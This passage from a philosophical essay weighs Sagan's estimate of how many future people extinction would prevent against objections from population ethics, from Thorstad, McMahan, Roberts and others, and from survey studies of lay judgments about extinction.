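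(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + (1 − *r*)³ + … = (1 − *r*)/*r*

With Sagan's 5 billion people in each century, the results are:

| Extinction risk per century | Expected future people | Extinction now, compared with a war that kills 500 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 25 billion | 60 times worse |
| 1 in 100 | 495 billion | 1,000 times worse |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 500 trillion | 1 million times worse |

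The last column includes the 5 billion people alive at the start and assumes a quick recovery from the smaller war. One in six is Ord's estimate in *The Precipice* of total existential risk over the next hundred years. It includes other permanent disasters, so it is too high for extinction alone. Ord also does not expect the risk to stay at that level.

Only the lowest risk in the table yields Sagan's 500 trillion people. The risk from natural causes might be that low. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite an estimate, based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived, that natural hazards have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of ending humanity in any year, or less than about 1 in 8,700 per century. For humanity to reach Sagan's number, the combined risk from all causes, including weapons, would have to average less than a tenth of that upper limit.

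The philosopher David Thorstad, one of the editors of *Essays on Longtermism*, turned this reasoning into an objection to longtermism in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023). People who urge action against existential risk often think the risk is high. But if it is high and stays high, humanity probably has a short future, so preventing extinction now would save fewer future people. In the simple model above, removing all of this century's risk raises the expected number of further centuries from (1 − *r*)/*r* to 1/*r*, a gain of exactly one century, or 5 billion people, whatever the value of *r*. Saving 5 billion people would be an enormous achievement, but someone who ignored the distant future would already have wanted to save about that many.

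The usual reply is that the risk will not stay high, an idea its proponents trace to Sagan himself. In *Pale blue dot*, Sagan (1994) observed that the technology that first allowed a species to wipe itself out also allowed it to travel to other planets. He called the dangerous period "the time of perils", expected it to last "a few centuries", and wrote that "our leverage on the future is high just now". A species that survived this period might spread to several worlds and be much harder to destroy.

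If he was right, the expected number of future people is again most of the 500 trillion. Suppose the risk is 1 in 6 per century for three centuries and 1 in 100,000 per century after that. Humanity then has a 58 percent chance of surviving the three centuries, and the expected number of future people is about 290 trillion. Removing the risk in the first century alone would add about 58 trillion, compared with 5 billion if the risk never falls. But if the risk falls only to 1 in 100, the expected total is about 300 billion and the gain about 59 billion.

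Thorstad answers that the reply works only if risk drops by a very large amount, and soon. He examines several reasons to expect such a drop, including the settlement of space, and finds none strong enough. A colony on Mars would protect humanity against an asteroid, but asteroids make up little of the danger that worries Ord and Bostrom. A self-sufficient colony may also be many centuries away, and human-made threats might still reach it.

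His objection works well against anyone who confidently multiplies by 500 trillion, but less well against someone who is unsure of that figure. Even a 1 percent chance that the risk soon falls to 1 in 100,000 per century and stays there would contribute about 5 trillion expected future people. By Sagan's way of counting, extinction would then be 10,000 times worse than a war that killed 500 million.

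## Is it a loss if people are never born?

Sagan's factor of a million holds only if a person who is never born counts as much as a person who dies. Without that premise, the factor drops to ten, as his opponents argued.

### The total view and its cost

The total view supports the premise most directly. It ranks outcomes by their total well-being, so adding good lives makes an outcome better. Well-being lost because someone died early counts the same as well-being missing because someone never existed. Giving the unborn equal weight is even slightly cautious, because in a static population where everyone lives to 100, the average victim of a war is 50 and loses 50 years of life, while a person who is never born loses all 100. If we count years of good life instead of people, Sagan's factor doubles to two million.

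But the total view can favour enormous populations whose lives are barely worth living. Suppose 10 billion people have excellent lives, with 100 units of well-being each, for a total of one trillion. Two trillion people with one unit each would have twice that total, so on this view the larger population would be better. Parfit named this the Repugnant Conclusion, and many philosophers reject the total view because of it.

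The premise is also hard to accept in ordinary life. If an unborn person counts as much as a person who dies, then a couple who decide not to have a child who would have been happy cause as great a loss as a death. Sagan gave no sign of believing that, but nothing in his arithmetic distinguishes the couple's decision from the loss of future generations.

### The objection that nobody is worse off

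Jan Narveson summed up the opposing position in the slogan that we favour making people happy, but are neutral about making happy people. *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?* (Roberts, 2025) defends a restricted form of this slogan. The slogan fits the person-affecting view, on which an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone who exists at some time. On this view, people who die in a war lose the rest of their lives, but people who are never conceived lose nothing because they never exist.

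In the nuclear debate, the view that people lose nothing by never being born could even count in favour of the weapons. McMahan quoted David Watt, a columnist for the London Times, who wrote in January 1983 that if the risks of deterrence were worth taking for ourselves, we need not shrink from taking them for our descendants. McMahan spelled out reasoning that could support this. If deterrence fails and everyone dies, future people lose nothing, since they will never exist. If the West disarms and the Soviet Union takes over, future people will exist and live under Soviet rule. Concern for their interests therefore seems to favour keeping the weapons.

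However, few people are neutral about every new life. Most think it would be wrong to have a child who was certain to suffer terribly and gain nothing from living. In *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?*, McMahan (2024) described the common-sense position that we have a reason not to create people whose lives would not be worth living, but no reason to create people just because their lives would be good. Philosophers call this the asymmetry.

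### McMahan's reply

McMahan's 1986 essay starts from the half of the asymmetry that almost everyone accepts, which is that it is wrong to create a miserable person. The effects on others can't fully explain this, because creating such a person would be wrong even if nobody else suffered. Another possible explanation is that it adds to the misery in the world, but McMahan thought it more plausible that it is bad for the person created. If creating someone with a terrible life harms that person, then creating someone with a good life benefits them. And if we have a moral reason to benefit people, we have a moral reason to create people whose lives would be good.

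He then looked for ways to avoid this conclusion. Someone might deny that we have any moral reason to benefit people, and say we only have reason not to harm them. But then it would not be wrong to let everyone's happiness decline sharply, even if we could prevent it with almost no sacrifice, as long as nobody suffered. Someone might instead hold that we are responsible only for what we do, not for what we fail to do, but that would excuse people who stand by while others come to harm.

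A more promising way to avoid the problem is what McMahan called the Complainant Requirement, the principle that an act is wrong only if it is bad, or worse, for someone. A miserable child can complain of having been born, but if a happy child is never born, no child exists to complain.

McMahan rejected the Complainant Requirement because of the non-identity problem, which he took from Parfit. Which people are born depends on who meets whom and exactly when they conceive their children. A large change in policy affects both, and after enough time everyone alive is someone who would not have existed without it. A government might choose a policy that slightly benefits people today but greatly lowers the quality of life in the further future, while leaving those lives worth living. The people living then could not complain, because they would never have existed under the better policy. Since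 nobody would be worse off, the requirement implies that the choice isn't wrong, but McMahan thought it clearly was.

The same point undermines the argument for deterrence that he drew from Watt's remark. Soviet rule would also change who was born, so most people who later lived under it could not say that it had made them worse off. If we still think it matters whether future people live in freedom, we need a more impersonal reason than harm to those particular people. McMahan argued that, from an impersonal standpoint, it matters more that people with worthwhile lives exist at all than that they live in freedom.

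That last step is open to doubt. The non-identity problem shows that some choices can be wrong without being worse for anyone, but it doesn't show that failing to create happy people is one of them. Someone could hold that if there are future people, they should be as well off as possible, and still see no reason to ensure there are any. McMahan himself said he accepted his conclusion "by default", because he knew of no other way out.

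### Where a critic can still resist

Roberts agrees with McMahan that people who might exist matter for their own sakes and that coming into existence with a good life is a benefit. But she holds that a loss, including a missed benefit, makes an outcome worse only if the person who bears it exists in that outcome. A miserable child's suffering therefore counts, but the benefit a happy child misses by never being born does not, because the child doesn't exist in the outcome where it is missed. This lets her keep the asymmetry without claiming that nobody can gain from being born.

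Her rule also handles some non-identity cases better than the Complainant Requirement does. It allows a comparison with any available outcome, not just the one the rival policy would have produced. So choosing the short-sighted policy can still be wrong if a third policy could have given the people of the poorer future better lives. But if no available policy would have been better for anyone who ends up existing, she has to say the short-sighted choice was no worse, and many people will find that as hard to believe as McMahan did.

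The asymmetry faces another difficulty, which Roberts takes from McMahan's recent work. Suppose we could populate a distant planet with a vast number of people. Most would certainly have good lives, but a much smaller number would have lives worse than no life at all. If misery counts against the plan but happiness doesn't count in its favor, we ought to leave the planet empty. Roberts replies that each possible settler would be far more likely to have a good life than a bad one, so the plan is permissible, just as a parent may sometimes take a good gamble on a child's behalf. But she accepts that the settled planet would be a worse outcome than the empty one because of its miserable minority.

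If we apply Roberts's ranking to the Earth, a future of 500 trillion people, some of them miserable, would be worse than a painless extinction. Mogensen has argued that the asymmetry does not support the view that people should stop having children. But anyone who keeps Roberts's ranking has to explain why humanity's survival would be better than an empty world. The natural explanation is that the happy lives have some value after all.

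McMahan has not settled how much people who might never be born count. In a 2024 paper that Roberts quotes, he described a dilemma. If the reason to create well-off people is weak, the reason to avoid extinction is weaker than many of us believe. But if the reason to create them is strong, people have a duty to have children far more often than most of us will accept.

Sagan's numbers are so large that even a weak reason to count unborn people may be enough for his argument. If an unborn person counts for only a thousandth as much as a person who dies, extinction is still about 1,000 times worse than a war that kills 500 million. But at that rate, 1,000 happy births would also make up for one death. Roberts objects to any such rate. She doesn't think that having twenty more children would make up for ruining the life of a two-year-old, and she doubts that any larger number would either.

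### Two planets

Even someone who accepts that unborn people matter has reason to doubt that their number explains why extinction is so bad. McMahan raised this problem in the 1986 essay. Suppose humanity will survive on Earth and could also settle another planet, which would roughly double the number of future people, with lives of the same quality. By Sagan's figures, if we don't settle it, 500 trillion people will never be born. Extinction on Earth would prevent the same number of lives, yet almost everyone would think it far worse.

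The deaths in a nuclear war cannot explain why extinction seems worse than failing to settle a planet, since we can imagine extinction coming about painlessly, through infertility. McMahan concluded that the reason to benefit people by creating them is only part of the explanation. Extinction would also rob our lives of much of their meaning, because we rely on later generations to continue our projects, preserve our culture and remember us. And it would end the development of that culture, which may have value apart from what it does for anyone alive now, whereas failing to settle a planet would do neither. In a note, McMahan added that his 1982 review had been unjust in criticising Schell for being unable to solve this problem, because he now thought the solution was implicit in Schell's book.

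A firm believer in the total view can accept that the empty planet is a tragedy. Bostrom came close to saying this in 2003, when he argued that, for a utilitarian, every delay in settling space wastes an enormous number of possible lives. It is also possible that we fail to imagine 500 trillion missing people in either case, and react to extinction because it is dramatic. Another response is that additional lives matter less when there are many already. That would make the second planet less important, but it would also reduce the value of Sagan's 500 trillion people, because most of them would come after a great many others.

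### Accounts that do not add up lives

McMahan's two extra reasons resemble Sagan's brief list of other losses, such as science, culture and the significance of our ancestors' lives. Later philosophers have developed several of these ideas into separate accounts.

Samuel Scheffler asked readers to imagine that they will live to a normal age, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He thought that knowing this would make many of our activities seem pointless, even though it would not shorten our lives. He concluded that, in a specific sense, humanity's survival matters more to us than our own, because we would find it much harder to care about other things without the prospect of successors (*Death and the Afterlife*, Boston Review). Michael Cholbi agrees that the hope for people after us probably has wide appeal, but does not think it requires the particular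 outlook on value that Scheffler describes.

This explains why the prospect of extinction would be terrible for the last generation, but it doesn't explain Sagan's ratio, because that generation would lose much the same whether humanity could otherwise have lasted a thousand years or ten million. In *On becoming extinct*, James Lenman (2002) used a similar thought to argue that it doesn't matter, from an impersonal point of view, when humanity disappears. People reasonably want successors who will remember them and value their work, but this is a personal and local concern. Some generation will have to be the last, and Lenman's view gives no impersonal reason to prefer that it be a later one.

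Johann Frick disagrees. In *On the survival of humanity* (2017), he contrasts the idea that we should maximise the number of happy lives with the idea that humanity has final value, or value for its own sake. We have reason to stop a great work of art from being lost, but we don't respond to its value by making as many copies as possible. On Frick's account, humanity deserves the same kind of care. This also helps explain the case of the two planets, because extinction destroys something of final value and leaving a planet empty does not.

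James Fanciullo argues in *Why Prevent Human Extinction?* against accounts that value humanity's survival in itself as well as the well-being of future people. One difficulty is that the two can conflict. If survival is valuable in itself, there might be some reason to continue the species even when most future lives would be miserable. Defenders of Frick's view could answer that only a humanity with decent lives is worth preserving, but then the value of survival would again depend largely on well-being.

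Patrick Kaczmarek and SJ Beard argue instead that causing extinction would wrong our forebears, many of whom gave up their comfort or their lives for the good of posterity. They say that ending humanity would make those sacrifices less worthwhile. This develops Sagan's remark about ancestors into an argument that extinction does have victims, although they are dead. Its weakness is that most past sacrifices were for children, grandchildren or compatriots who have already lived and benefited. It is hard to see how a farmer who fed a family through a fourteenth-century famine is wronged if nobody is alive in a million years.

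Elizabeth Finneron-Burns rejects most of these extra losses. As a contractualist, she holds that an act is wrong when individuals could reasonably reject a principle that allowed it. People who never exist cannot reject anything, and the loss of civilisation does not in itself give any individual grounds for complaint. The remaining objections to extinction are the suffering and early deaths of people who do exist, and their distress at knowing that humanity is about to end. On her view, killing everyone in a nuclear war would be gravely wrong, but it would not be wrong for everyone to freely choose to have no children if this caused no such harm.

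Her position is close to what Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, calls an equivalence view, on which extinction is only as bad as the way it happens. Torres contrasts this with further-loss views, on which the end of humanity is an additional loss, and pro-extinctionist views, on which it would be better if humanity did not continue. Sagan held a further-loss view, and so do Frick and Scheffler, though they don't rely on his arithmetic.

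### What people judge when asked

Parfit expected most people to disagree with him about how much worse extinction is than near-extinction. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested a version of his comparison of three outcomes in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They replaced the nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe and lowered the death toll of near-extinction from 99% to 80% to make recovery more plausible. Participants ranked the three outcomes, and large majorities put no catastrophe first and extinction last. Those participants then said whether the step from no catastrophe to 80% dead was worse than the step from 80% to 100%, or the reverse.

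The researchers randomly assigned people to different versions of the question. One replaced the humans with zebras, and in another the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third added a reminder to consider the long-term consequences. In the last version, humanity recovered from any catastrophe short of extinction and enjoyed a very long future that was better than today in every way. The main samples were 1,251 British adults, 855 American adults and 196 Oxford students. The researchers also asked 71 people who considered reducing existential risk their most important cause.

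The table gives the share, among those who ranked the outcomes as expected, who thought the last step to extinction was worse.

| Version of the question | British adults | American adults | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further information | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras instead of humans | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility instead of death | 47% | 29% | – | – |
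| Reminder of the long run | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Very good, very long future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right about what most people think when nobody prompts them. Schubert and colleagues concluded that people focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long run. The reminder raised the share in both countries, but only to about half of the British participants and fewer than half of the Americans. The sterility version, which avoided the deaths, had a smaller effect in the United States, where it was not statistically significant.

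The large majorities for the last version are harder to interpret. That version described a wonderful future, but it also included a guaranteed recovery, which in the reminder was only possible, and it stated that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. Participants may have been thinking of the missing people, the missing happiness or the lost culture. In a separate sample, 183 Americans rated whether a new happy person makes the world better, and their answers averaged 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to the midpoint. People who count unborn lives as Sagan did would probably agree more strongly than that. However, participants who agreed more strongly were also somewhat more likely to think extinction bad.

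Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, repeated the simpler question of whether extinction would be bad. Between 66% and 70% of participants in two American samples and one Chinese sample thought so, compared with 78% of Americans in the earlier research. The reasons the Americans endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who died. The study did not compare extinction with near-extinction, and no other team seems to have repeated the earlier experiment that did. Even a perfect replication could not show whether people's beliefs about unborn lives are right.

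### Harm to people now alive

If unborn people do count, large numbers of them could seem to excuse terrible acts. A leader who multiplied Sagan's total by a one-in-a-million cut in the risk of extinction might conclude that it was right to kill 100 million people for that cut. Torres, a former supporter of longtermism, has warned in essays since 2021 that the view could lead people to justify atrocities, or to neglect the suffering of the poor, for the sake of a vast imagined future. Roberts worries that if extinction is the worst outcome, it might be permissible to make everyone who ever lives much worse off for the tiniest chance that the species survives forever.

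Longtermists usually reply that people have rights that we must not violate, even to bring about a better outcome. Greaves and MacAskill, for example, base their claim about what we ought to do on decisions that involve no serious constraints of this kind. Longtermists can add that nobody could know that a massacre would lower the risk of extinction by one in a million, and that it would very probably make the world more dangerous.

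This is a good answer to the leader with the terrible sum, but only if the rights still apply when the stakes are enormous. Many people who believe in such rights think they can be overridden to prevent a great enough disaster, and on Sagan's count even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction is worth more than preventing any ordinary disaster. Rights against harm also don't determine how to divide a budget. A government that moved money from hospitals to preventing extinction might violate nobody's rights, and whether it was justified would depend on how much unborn people count. When Coleman and colleagues asked Americans to rank eight priorities for society, reducing the risk of extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.
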